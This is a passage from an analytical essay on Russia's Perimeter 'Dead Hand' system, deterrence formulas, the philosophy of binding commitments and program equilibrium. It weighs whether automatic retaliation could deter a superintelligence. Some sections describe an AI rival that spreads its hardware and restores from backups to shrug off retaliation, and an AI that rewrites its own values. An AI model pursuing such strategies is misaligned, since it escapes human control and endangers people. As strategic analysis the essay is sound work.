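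Several well-placed people have also described a version of Perimeter in which the bunker was empty, or the actions of anyone inside made no difference, but their accounts contradict each other.

| Who | When | What they said about a fully automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Oleg Belyakov, head of the Communist Party's defence industry department | 1985, in an internal memo | The proposal had not received enough attention |
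| Korobushin | 1992 | It was in place and needed nobody to push a button, but it was off except in a crisis |
| Surikov | 1993 | His team designed it, but the head of the General Staff rejected it |
| Andrian Danilevich, a general | Early 1990s | The Soviets explored the idea but stopped development because it was too dangerous and unreliable |
| Viktor Khalin, a retired general who helped develop Perimeter | After the mid-2000s | Russia can now retaliate in either "automated" or "automatic" mode |

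Surikov's account is the most detailed. In the interview that Hines and colleagues published, he said that he and his staff had designed the whole trigger, including seismic, light and radiation sensors, and that his institute's director and the party secretary for military industry had both approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it on Korobushin's advice. If this is right, Korobushin had helped to block the same device that he described as working a year before Surikov's interview.

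The interviews are weak evidence by themselves. The interviewers wrote up both conversations from notes, years after the events, and *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) records that several interviewees agreed with Korobushin that the Soviets had deployed the automatic trigger for use in crises. But Belyakov's memo, written at the time, supports Surikov, because an official would hardly complain in 1985 that a proposal was being neglected if the system was already in service. The chapter on Soviet forces gives a similar history. Under the original plan, leaders could activate Perimeter early in a crisis, and it would launch the command rockets by itself unless ordered to stop within a set time. The Soviets dropped this plan because they might have been unable to stop the launch.

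Soviet engineers very probably designed an automatic trigger, and the military very probably did not rely on it in the 1980s. It is less clear whether the equipment could have run automatically. Podvig's account of this has changed. *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), a post on his website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, says that the Soviet Union never built the automatic machine. In 2026, he wrote that the automatic capability already existed in the 1980s, although the Soviets did not operate the system that way. One possible explanation is that the hardware could run automatically but the operating rules did not allow it.

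In Khalin's automated mode, the machinery gathers the evidence and a person decides whether to launch. In his automatic mode, the leaders switch the system on and it launches when its conditions are met, without another human decision. Podvig doubts that this difference in the final step matters much, because an operator deep inside a mountain who turns a key whenever a red light comes on could be replaced by a wire. He worries more about the earlier steps, in which machines and people under pressure assess the warning data and leaders issue the preliminary command.

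There is some evidence that people do add a check. In the 1970s, the Rocket Forces' command centre sent out a preliminary command by mistake. According to Yarynich, only one missile division raised its readiness in response, while the others recognised the error. But those officers were working in peacetime and had good reason to think that something was wrong. The officers in the bunker would have instruments indicating nuclear explosions, no contact with Moscow and nobody to ask.

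As the Soviets normally ran Perimeter, an enemy attack would ready the system but a person would still have to fire the weapons, as on the British submarines. In automatic mode, it would be a real version of Kahn's Homicide Pact Machine, which fires an ordinary arsenal without a human decision.

### Why did the Soviets keep it secret?

Perimeter had been in operation for eight years before Blair revealed it to the public. A commitment can't deter an adversary who doesn't know about it, as Thomas Schelling had warned and Kubrick had joked in his film. At least one Soviet official, Belyakov, understood this and proposed in a memo to switch on the fully automatic system during a crisis "with a notification to the adversary".

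Moscow's silence looks especially odd because American strategy was moving towards the kind of attack that Perimeter was supposed to defeat. In 1980, President Carter signed a directive on nuclear war that, according to published accounts, envisaged striking Soviet leaders and command posts early. Korobushin told his interviewer that such an attack would have been futile because of the Dead Hand. Moscow had never explained that to the Americans who might have ordered one, and they could watch the 1984 exercise without learning what it was for.

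Thompson offers two explanations. One is that the Soviets feared the Americans would work out how to disable the system. The other, which he considers more important, is that its main purpose was to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. Thompson quotes another of his Soviet sources, Alexander Zheleznyakov, who said the aim was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". Yarynich likewise praised Perimeter for relieving politicians and generals of sole responsibility for the decision.

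This could work as follows. Suppose that the early-warning system reports an attack, and the leaders cannot tell whether the report is true.

| | The attack is real | The warning is false |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | Both countries lie in ruins | The Soviet Union starts a nuclear war by mistake |
| Wait, without Perimeter | The Soviet Union lies in ruins and may be unable to retaliate | Nothing happens |
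| Wait, with Perimeter | Both countries lie in ruins | Nothing happens |

Without Perimeter, leaders who wait to confirm a warning of attack may lose their only chance to retaliate, which gives them a reason to launch before they are sure. Perimeter lets them wait, and so avoid a catastrophe if the warning is false, because the country will still strike back if the attack is real. This holds only if enough missiles survive the attack, since Perimeter protects only the launch order.

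This is a good argument for building such a system, but there is little evidence that the Soviets built Perimeter for this reason, only the recollections of two insiders more than twenty years later. Other insiders describe plans that don't fit this explanation well. Korobushin said his main objective was to be able to launch as soon as sensors detected enemy missiles, and Surikov said the basic Soviet position was to strike first if war looked certain. Podvig, however, believes that from the early 1970s the Soviets planned mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate. If he is right, Perimeter supported an existing policy of waiting, whereas Korobushin's account would make it more of a backup in case a quick launch failed.

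Perimeter's calming purpose also does not fully explain the secrecy. The system could calm Soviet leaders even if the Americans had never heard of it, but it would have calmed them just as much if the Americans had known, and it would have been a stronger deterrent. Fear of sabotage seems a better explanation, perhaps together with the ordinary Soviet habit of keeping military matters secret.

### American and British answers to the same problem

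The United States had its own command rockets, called the Emergency Rocket Communications System. The War Zone, in *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*, describes Perimeter as very similar, since in both systems a rocket carries the launch order to forces that may have lost every other link. The American rockets relayed an order that a person had given, and the crews who received it still had to carry it out. The Air Force retired the rockets in 1991.

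American presidents relied on pre-delegation in case nobody was left to give an order. They authorised other people in advance to order a launch under stated conditions. Blair wrote in 1993 that these conditions resembled those in the Soviet system, notably lost contact with national authorities and signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Such arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. Blair (2014) adds that the journalist Eric Schlosser had since obtained declassified documents setting out the terms, which gave conditional authority to senior and even mid-grade generals and admirals. Schlosser also obtained secret American studies, which all concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the country's leaders and destroy their means of sending orders, the same kind of attack that the Soviet Union feared.

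Blair thought the Soviets automated retaliation because they were unwilling to share the authority to launch, and he called pre-delegation "anathema" to their political culture. But if officers in the bunker make the final decision, Perimeter is a kind of pre-delegation too. The Soviet officers received their authority only when the leaders activated the system, and could use it only after sensors had registered an attack, whereas American commanders had theirs all the time. The American arrangement was harder to disable because it had no activation step for a surprise attack to prevent, but it also gave more people a constant opportunity to misjudge a situation.

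Britain's letters of last resort, sealed instructions to its submarine commanders, solve the problem with the least machinery. They need no sensors or command rockets, and a prime minister can use them to forbid retaliation, an option Perimeter's designers don't seem to have provided. Officials destroy the letters unopened when a prime minister leaves office, but the letters' existence is public knowledge. The Soviets, by contrast, kept Perimeter's existence secret, and the United States kept the terms of its pre-delegation top secret.

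### A proposal for an American Dead Hand

In August 2019, the American defence scholars Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin published *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* on the website War on the Rocks. They worried that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles might leave a president too few minutes to recognise an attack, choose a response and send the order. They suggested that the United States might need an AI-based system, with responses decided in advance, that could detect an attack, decide what to do and direct the nuclear forces.

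The reaction was mostly hostile. Luke O'Brien argued on the same website that an American dead hand should remain a "dead issue". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that nobody was keener than he was to bring AI into the military, but that nuclear command and control was the one area that made him hesitate.

Despite the name, the system they described would differ from Perimeter because it would have to act on a warning alone, before the incoming missiles landed. Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions, after which there is much less need to hurry. The proposed system would therefore remove the chance to wait and see, which is Perimeter's main attraction in the calming argument. The need for such speed is also doubtful while American submarines at sea can survive an attack on the homeland. The submarines would still need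 an order, but pre-delegation or command rockets could supply one without automating the decision to retaliate.

### Perimeter in 2025 and 2026

Russian officials now find it useful to mention the Dead Hand. On 31 July 2025, while trading insults with Donald Trump on social media, former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev told him to remember how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be, while joking that no such thing existed. The next day Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response. The exchange showed that the system's reputation could serve as a threat, though it revealed nothing about the system's condition.

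Danwatch, a Danish news organisation, published better information in September 2026. Its *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) came out of a joint investigation with The Sunday Times and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group. Danwatch had collected more than two million Russian procurement documents, which show that between 2018 and 2024 the military bought more than 600 kilometres of electric cable and enough steel for three Eiffel Towers. These were for Object 1335, a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals.

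Podvig accepts that Russia carried out a major upgrade but rejects the word "reactivated", because nobody had ever switched the system off. The Dossier Center found a photograph of a poster with a history of the military unit at the bunker. According to the poster, the first proposals date from the late 1970s, construction began in 1982, and work has continued under Russian presidents. Podvig sees no sign in the evidence that the bunker's function has changed. The command rockets have been through several generations, and according to Khodorkovsky the military planned to receive the newest, based on the Yars missile, by 2025.

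Experts disagree about the motive for the upgrade. Yesina (2026), in *Russia Has Modernised the "Perimeter" Nuclear Retaliation System*, an article for the Russian government's newspaper, quotes Lewis as saying that Russia is worried about growing American capabilities. A Norwegian intelligence scholar connects the upgrade to the bunker-busting bombs the United States has used in Iran. Podvig thinks it is a mistake to read paranoia into the project, because any nuclear power needs a command system that can survive an attack.

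Khalin's statement about an automatic mode is the best evidence that Perimeter could now work without a final human decision. He helped to develop the system and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component, so he should know whether it has such a mode. But he was writing in a veterans' newspaper about what the equipment can do, and Russia's leaders might never select that mode.

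The old secrecy has largely gone. Two days after the investigation appeared, the state news site Vesti published Tyulyubaeva (2026), *Expert Khodarenok Explained the Purpose of Russia's "Perimeter" System*, which reported a Russian military analyst's comments. He said that an enemy might hope to escape retaliation by paralysing Russia's leadership, but would never escape it, because Perimeter would activate the nuclear forces.

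## When an automatic threat deters a first strike

Even if Perimeter worked exactly as that Russian analyst promised, an enemy might still attack. It might expect to recover from the retaliation, or fear that the system would go off by mistake whatever it did. An automatic threat deters a first strike only if five premises are true:

1. Enough of the device and its weapons will survive the attack.
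2. The device will then fire.
3. The rival knows this in time, before it decides whether to attack.
4. The harm outweighs what the rival would gain.
5. The device will not fire if the rival holds back.

If they are all true, a rival that weighs its options does better by not attacking. Automation by itself helps only with the second, and only for attacks the trigger can detect.

### How big a prize would justify an attack?

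A simple formula combines the first, second and fourth premises. The finance scholar David Tan derives it in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), which compares a nuclear standoff with the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people.

In the standoff, a state is deciding whether to strike first. The attack costs it *I*. With probability π it destroys the victim's weapons before they can retaliate, and wins a prize worth *V*. Otherwise it suffers damage *D*. If it holds back, it gains and loses nothing. Attacking and holding back are equally good when

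πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0

and solving for *V* gives the threshold

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

The state gains by attacking only if the prize is worth more than V*. This threshold rises with the damage and grows without limit as the chance of escaping retaliation falls towards zero.

Tan treats π as a single number, but an attacker can escape retaliation either because the victim's weapons are gone or because nobody uses them. This extension, which is not in Tan's paper, separates the two. Let *s* be the chance that enough forces survive to do the damage, and *r* the chance that they are used if they survive. Then 1 − π = s × r. The table sets D = 100 and I = 1 and compares hesitant human leaders (r = 0.2) with a device that always fires (r = 1).

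| Chance that enough forces survive (*s*) | Threshold when r = 0.2 | Threshold when r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 102 |
| 0.9 | 23 | 910 |

In the middle row, automation raises the threshold from about 12 to 102, so the prize would have to be more than eight times as valuable to justify an attack. But automation alone raises only *r*, not *s*, which also depends on how hard the device is to destroy. In the top row, even certain retaliation leaves the threshold at 6. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Those states may well be in the top row, where automation helps least.

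The benefit is also smaller when the rival already expects retaliation. Suppose it thought human leaders were 90% likely to use their surviving weapons. With *s* at 0.5, automation would raise the threshold only from 84 to 102.

### Would the weapons survive an AI lead?

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six things an attacker must do: stop the victim from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, destroy its mobile launchers, destroy its silos, intercept any missiles that survive, and overcome its own reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that the main obstacle has always been money rather than physics. For example, satellites with radar can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and underwater drones could then follow it, but watching every ocean this way would take an enormous number of satellites and drones.

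AI could make all this much cheaper by doing most of the engineering. Pimpale gives the example of a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor. At those prices missile defence is uneconomic, but if the interceptor cost only $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. This is a good argument about the direction of change, but the example requires the interceptor's price to fall a hundredfold. Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would only bring the interceptor down to the missile's price of $1 million.

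Two scholars at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argue the opposite in an 80000_Hours (2026) interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*. They point out that seawater blocks radar and most other signals, and that an attacker would have to find every submarine at the same moment, since a single one can carry up to 200 warheads. Many defences are cheap, such as netting over roads, decoy launchers and recordings of a submarine played through an underwater loudspeaker. The attacker also can't rehearse against the real target, so its leaders would have to risk their country on an untested plan. The political scientist James Fearon also argues, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability.

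Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that a surviving 5% of the Russian or Chinese arsenal could still do vast damage to the United States. In the formula, *s* is the chance that enough weapons survive, not the share that survive. A first strike that reliably destroyed 95% of an arsenal would leave *s* close to 1 if the other 5% were enough.

Missile defence complicates this, because it has to stop only the missiles that survive the first strike. China has about 600 warheads, so if 5% survived, it would have 30 left. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* cites an estimate that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably stop one North Korean missile, since most of them would be over the wrong part of the planet at any moment. At that rate, the tens of thousands of interceptors that Pimpale envisages could stop at most a few dozen missiles launched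 together. That would be useless against a full arsenal, but it might be enough after a very successful first strike. Missile defence combined with the ability to carry out such a strike is therefore more dangerous than either alone.

A large nuclear power could probably still retaliate after a first strike by a rival with a modest lead in AI. This is much less certain if the lead is very large or the arsenal is small.

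### Attacks that the trigger misses

Perimeter's sensors detect nuclear explosions. If a superintelligence could disable an arsenal with drones or by hacking, there might be no nuclear explosions, in which case a device with this kind of trigger would not fire.

A rival might also avoid a first strike. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a state with a huge technological lead that makes a series of demands, each too small to justify nuclear war, while it weakens its opponent with propaganda and deniable sabotage. According to the essay, this strategy is difficult because nobody can predict when a human leader will decide to retaliate. A fixed trigger would remove that difficulty, because a rival that knew the rule could stay just below the limit, as it could with Herman Kahn's rule of five explosions.

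A device aimed at a particular enemy also has to identify the attacker. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) points out that satellites can trace a missile launch, but that AI might lead to weapons whose origin is very hard to establish, such as sophisticated cyberattacks and slow-acting biological weapons. AI-generated disinformation could also shift the blame onto someone else. If a rival expects the device to identify a third country as the attacker, or to identify no one, *r* is low however reliably the machinery works. Kahn's doomsday machine does not have this problem, because it kills everyone, including the attacker.

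### Does the rival believe in the device?

The numbers in the formula are the rival's estimates. If a device is certain to fire but the rival puts *r* at 0.2, the threshold in the middle row is still 12. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, note that a state might find it hard to communicate a threat of automated retaliation credibly. (Proving that a device works without showing the rival how to disable it is a problem of its own.)

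Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested in an experiment whether people find automated threats more believable. They asked British respondents to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to use a nuclear weapon if NATO responded with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version President Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically.

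| | 800 members of the public, 2023 | 117 members of Parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | About 12 percentage points higher if automated | 39.1% if automated, 38.5% if not; no significant difference |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower if automated: 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% | About 9 points lower if automated |

A second public survey used milder wording that did not say a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy the threat was no longer statistically significant.

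Automation made the politicians less willing to defy Russia, even though they did not think it made a launch much more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with a computer, or may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters.

These results only modestly support using automation to deter a first strike. The scenario involved defending an ally against Russian aggression. Respondents also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. In a real crisis the rival might doubt this, and Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that such doubt could weaken the threat. A superintelligence would presumably judge the device by examining the evidence for it, so we can infer little about what it would believe from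 the reactions of British voters and politicians.

The rival also has to learn about the device early enough. A superintelligence might attack very soon after it becomes able to, so the owner would have to reveal the device well before the rival became dangerous.

### A rival that can restore itself from backups

The premise about harm is the most likely to fail for superintelligences. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* pointed out that an AI system can spread its hardware widely and restore destroyed copies from backups. A human government would be very unlikely to consider losing 99% of its people a victory, but an AI system might accept losing 99% of its own side if the enemy lost everything, because the surviving 1% could rebuild and then expand without opposition.

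Backups reduce the damage, since the attacker loses time rather than everything it values. They may also let the attacker keep the prize after retaliation, whereas Tan's formula assumes that it wins the prize only if it escapes. If the attacker keeps the prize either way, the condition becomes V − (1 − π)D − I = 0, which lowers the threshold to I + (1 − π)D. The next table, which also goes beyond Tan's paper, compares the cases for a device that always fires. A damage of 5 represents an attacker that can rebuild.

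| What retaliation does to the attacker | Threshold when s = 0.5 | Threshold when s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Damage of 100, and it loses the prize | 102 | 910 |
| Damage of 5, and it keeps the prize | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Damage of 5, and it loses the prize | 7 | 55 |

In the second row, even a device that is very likely to survive and certain to fire hardly deters a first strike. The prize might be enormous if the winner could use all the resources within its reach.

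Threatening to destroy every copy of such a rival would deter it, but the dispersal that could keep a retaliatory device alive would also keep the attacker's backups alive. The device could instead destroy what both sides want, such as the energy supplies and factories that the winner would need in order to expand (the bottom row). Denying the prize raises the threshold tenfold when *s* is 0.9, but only doubles it when *s* is 0.5, because the attacker then has an even chance of winning the prize undamaged. So this kind of threat works well only if retaliation is nearly certain. Carrying it out would also destroy resources that surviving humans need, which makes the device close to a doomsday machine.

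Goldstein and Salib describe how a weaker state might threaten to cause a nuclear winter by detonating a hidden stockpile of its own weapons. The winter would be terrible for any country that depends on harvests, but for an AI system that did not care about people, the main danger would be to its power supply and equipment.

A superintelligence acting for a government is easier to threaten, as long as the government cares about its citizens. That concern may not last. According to a reply beneath the same essay, once machines run the economy and the military, leaders who are safe themselves have less practical reason to protect civilians and may put them at greater risk.

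Generous, Cook and Pruet go further and argue that the promise of retaliation cannot coerce an AI system outside human control, because deterrence needs an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh costs and change its behaviour. But a superintelligence should be better than a human government at all three. The difficulty is instead finding something that it values and cannot replace, which may exist even for a system with many backups.

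Experiments with current AI models provide little evidence about whether an automatic threat would deter a superintelligence. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT played leaders in simulated nuclear crises. After one model used tactical nuclear weapons, its opponent de-escalated in only 4 of 28 cases. But the models had nothing of their own to lose, whereas a superintelligence would face a threat to its own existence. The study also measured reactions to simulated strikes rather than to threats.

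### Holding back has to be safe

Tan's nuclear formula assumes that a state which does not attack is safe. A device that might fire anyway weakens this assumption. Let *f* be the chance of a false trigger if the rival holds back, and suppose that it would do the same damage as retaliation. Holding back is then worth −fD instead of zero, and the threshold falls to

V* = (I + (1 − π − f)D) / π

The probability of a false trigger, *f*, is another addition to Tan's model. With *D* = 100, *I* = 1 and an even chance of escaping retaliation, the threshold is 102 if the device never misfires, 82 if *f* is 0.1, and only 2 if *f* is 0.5. In the last case the rival is as likely to suffer the damage by waiting as by attacking, so the damage gives it no reason to wait, however large *D* is. A successful first strike would also remove the danger of a false trigger.

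In Schwartz and Horowitz's experiment, members of the public thought Russia about 13 percentage points more likely to use nuclear weapons by mistake if its system was automated, though members of Parliament saw no significant difference. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might encourage a target to back down. That makes sense if backing down ends the danger, for example because the other side then switches the system off. With a permanent device, the danger remains even after the target has met every demand.

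### Does a race to AGI leave room for a second strike?

In Tan's model of the AGI race, the prospect of a worse catastrophe likewise does not make waiting more attractive. The owner of the first AGI wins nearly everything if it is safe, but an unsafe AGI causes a catastrophe that hits both sides, whoever built it, so waiting offers no protection. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect" and concludes that the race offers no credible second strike, because a state with a safe AGI would dominate its rival in every domain, including the military one.

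This conclusion depends on how completely the winner dominates, which Tan assumes rather than demonstrates. A country that lost the race would still have its nuclear weapons when the winner switched on its AGI. The winner would need time to find a way to disarm it, build whatever that required and become confident that it would work, and the loser could use that time too. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that existing nuclear weapons mainly give a country time to develop other ways to retaliate. While the attacker is unsure of success, the defender can add more options, which prolongs the attacker's doubt.

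Generous, Cook and Pruet, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, also think a wide variety of retaliatory options is the safer choice. They say the United States has developed many options that it chose not to deploy and that don't share the weaknesses of its present forces. They also say AI will help it find more. They admit that this could start a destabilising arms race.

The reply works only if the defender can adapt faster than the attacker advances, and nuclear forces change slowly. Construction of the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead usually take about ten years. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. Before the last of the twelve submarines first deployed, sensing would be fifty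 years beyond the level expected at the end of their service. This is an illustration, not a forecast, of how a weapon could become obsolete before it enters service.

The defender also has to notice that it is in danger. Winter-Levy observes in the 80,000 Hours interview that everyone would see a country filling the ocean with sensors or building a vast missile defence. But a country that used AI to learn more from the intelligence it already collects might give no sign of it.

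*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that China will keep its deterrent because it has its own AI industry and could respond quickly. Russia has far more warheads but little ability to compete in AI, so the essay predicts that rivals will outgrow it rather than defeat it in war. Small nuclear powers are the most exposed because they have fewer weapons for an attacker to destroy or intercept and fewer resources to build more.

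States that doubt they could retaliate against a superintelligence might try to stop the race to build one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states should expect rivals to sabotage any aggressive bid for dominance through AI. Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that this could mean cyberattacks on data centres or even physical strikes on them and their power supplies. Such a threat does not require weapons that can survive a superintelligence's attack, because the sabotage would happen before the superintelligence existed.

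## Whether a rational agent needs a machine to bind itself

A state that wants its threat of retaliation to be credible could build a device to carry out the threat. But the device would be unnecessary if the state's leaders, or a superintelligence acting for them, could resolve to retaliate and then follow through. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a rational agent can do this when it knows that retaliating would do no good.

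### Kavka's paradox

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagined a nation that has no reliable protection against a nuclear attack except the threat to retaliate. Bluffing is risky because spies or leaks could give it away. Yet the nation knows that retaliating would be wrong, since it would kill millions of innocent people and might even produce enough fallout to destroy the human race. Kavka called this a Special Deterrent Situation. An agent is in one if it correctly believes four things:

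1. It probably has to intend to harm innocent people, if attacked, in order to prevent a terrible and unjust attack.
2. The intention would very probably prevent the attack.
3. The harm it threatens is very large, but no larger than roughly the harm of the attack.
4. If the attack came anyway, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Kavka concluded that such an agent would be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. This is a paradox because most people think intending to do wrong is itself wrong. Someone who plans a murder is hardly less guilty if the victim dies of a heart attack first. Anthony Kenny used this principle to argue that nuclear deterrence is immoral. Kavka replied that a deterrent intention has effects of its own, and if it works, there is no attack to retaliate against.

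But a rational and morally good agent may be unable to form the intention to retaliate. It knows that it would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, and promising itself to retaliate does not change them. Kavka described such a person as "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". The person may be able to form the intention only by corrupting himself, for example through a re-education programme that makes him vengeful.

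Kavka compared this with giving the decision to someone eager to punish or programming a machine to retaliate, two familiar ways to make a threat credible. He pointed out that an agent's own altered future self could serve the same purpose. He also thought few real situations would meet his first condition, because people can often bluff. Bluffing would be harder for an AI system if its rival had a copy of its code.

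### Gauthier's defence of carrying out the threat

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1984 that retaliating could be rational. According to MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, Gauthier's theory is that an intention is rational if forming it gives the agent the best prospects, and an action is rational if it was rational to intend it.

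Suppose that in the game between A and B, A is 50% likely to attack if B does not intend to retaliate, but only 5% likely if B does. B's expected payoff is −50 without the intention (0.5 × −100) and about −5 with it (0.05 × −101), so B should form the intention. If A attacks anyway, retaliating lowers B's payoff from −100 to −101, but on Gauthier's theory B should still retaliate, because doing so is part of the plan that had the highest expected payoff when B adopted it.

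Kavka's toxin puzzle shows the appeal of this view. A rich scholar will pay someone a million dollars at midnight if he believes that the person intends to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin causes a day's misery but no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at detecting insincerity, but the person keeps the money even without drinking the toxin. By morning, drinking it would bring only misery, so it is hard to see how a rational person could intend to do so the night before.

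Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, noted that a machine could solve this problem. The person could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in the mouth and a time lock that releases the toxin at eight. He argued that if a million dollars is worth the toxin and an unpleasant night, it must be better to decide to drink the toxin and avoid the night on the couch. By the same reasoning, an agent with enough resolve would not need a retaliation device.

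The American philosopher David Lewis rejected Gauthier's theory in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984). He argued that forming an intention to retaliate and later retaliating are different acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. Gauthier had called it inconsistent to accept a policy while rejecting the actions it requires, but Lewis saw nothing inconsistent in approving of one act and condemning the other. He did think it sad that the right act might cause the wrong one.

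Lewis seems to be right about B's position after the attack. Nothing B does then can affect whether A attacked, and the good prospects that justified the plan are gone. Gauthier could answer that an agent known to reason like Lewis cannot make the threat. That is a real disadvantage, and it gives the agent a reason to find some other way to bind itself, but it does not make retaliating a good idea.

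### Why Gauthier changed his mind

Gauthier withdrew his defence of such threats in *Assure and Threaten*. He still thought it can be rational to keep a promise when doing so no longer benefits the person who made it. In his example, two farmers need each other's help, and the one who harvests a week earlier gets it by promising to help in return. Once his own harvest is in, he gains nothing by keeping the promise, but he is still better off than if he had promised nothing and harvested alone. A threat is different because the agent has to carry it out only if the threat has failed, and then ends up worse off than if it had never made the threat.

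Gauthier's revised test is whether an agent that carries out its commitment expects to do better than if it had never committed itself. B fails this test, because it gets −101 by retaliating and would have had at least −100 without the threat. A general policy of making threats can pass. For example, a firm might always retaliate against competitors that cut prices, because its gains when the policy works outweigh its losses when it does not. But no gains could make up for the failure of a threat if that failure would bring complete disaster on the agent. Gauthier called this an apocalyptic threat and concluded that a rational agent cannot sincerely make one.

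MacIntosh argued that an agent should change its aims if doing so would better serve its present ones. A nation that wants to minimise harm should therefore come to value retaliation, so that retaliating would serve its new aim.

### An agent that can rewrite itself

People can change their own values only slowly and unreliably, but an AI system that could edit its code or retrain itself might change its values quickly. The table applies each philosopher's view to such a system, although none of them was writing about software.

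| View | What the agent should do before an attack | Retaliation after an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Kavka | Make itself vengeful if nothing else will deter | Wrong, though the altered agent would do it |
| Gauthier in 1984 | Resolve to retaliate, with no need to alter itself | Rational |
| Lewis | Give itself the intention, but only if deterrence really needs it | Wrong |
| Gauthier in 1994 | Accept that it cannot sincerely threaten disaster, unless it makes itself irrational or uses a device | Irrational |
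| MacIntosh | Change its aims so that it values retaliation | Rational, given the new aims |

The agent can make an apocalyptic threat by willpower alone only under the theory that Gauthier abandoned. Under the others, it must change itself, use a device or do without the threat.

A desire that an agent writes into itself might not last, however. Lewis observed that an intention needs a desire behind it, and that an implanted desire may not fit with the agent's other desires. Suppose a superintelligence gives itself a desire to retaliate but still cares about the people it protects. After an attack, its concern for the survivors would give it a reason to delete the new desire. It could prevent this by changing its other goals, but then it might no longer care about protecting anyone. Or it could make the new desire impossible to delete, which would amount to building a retaliation device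 inside itself.

### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have a model of agents that bind themselves in code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it to papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988, and to later work by Rubinstein and by Tennenholtz, who introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The numbers below are illustrative payoffs for one player.

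| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting pays more whatever the other player does. So two rational players both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if they both cooperated. The program version works as follows:

1. Each player submits a program and cannot change it afterwards.
2. Each program receives the other program's code.
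3. Each program chooses to cooperate or defect.
4. The players receive the payoffs for those choices.

All four writers describe a program, nicknamed CliqueBot, that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If one player switches to a different program, CliqueBot defects against it, so that player gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Neither player can gain by switching, which makes this a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so reading code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

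CliqueBot is fragile because it defects if the other program differs from it by even one character. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses a sturdier program called DupocBot, which cooperates only if it can prove, within a length limit, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the limit is high enough, even though each needs a proof about the other.

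A program can also simulate its opponent and cooperate if the simulated opponent does. To avoid an endless chain of simulations, it sometimes cooperates without running one. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that this method can work against programs that are hard to interpret.

### A program that retaliates if and only if attacked

The same idea applies to the game between A and B:

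1. B submits a program that retaliates if A attacks and otherwise does nothing.
2. A reads it and sees that attacking would bring −100, while holding back would bring 0.
3. A submits a program that does not attack.
4. Both get 0, and neither could do better by submitting something else.

Unlike in the original game, B has no later choice to make, so A can believe the threat.

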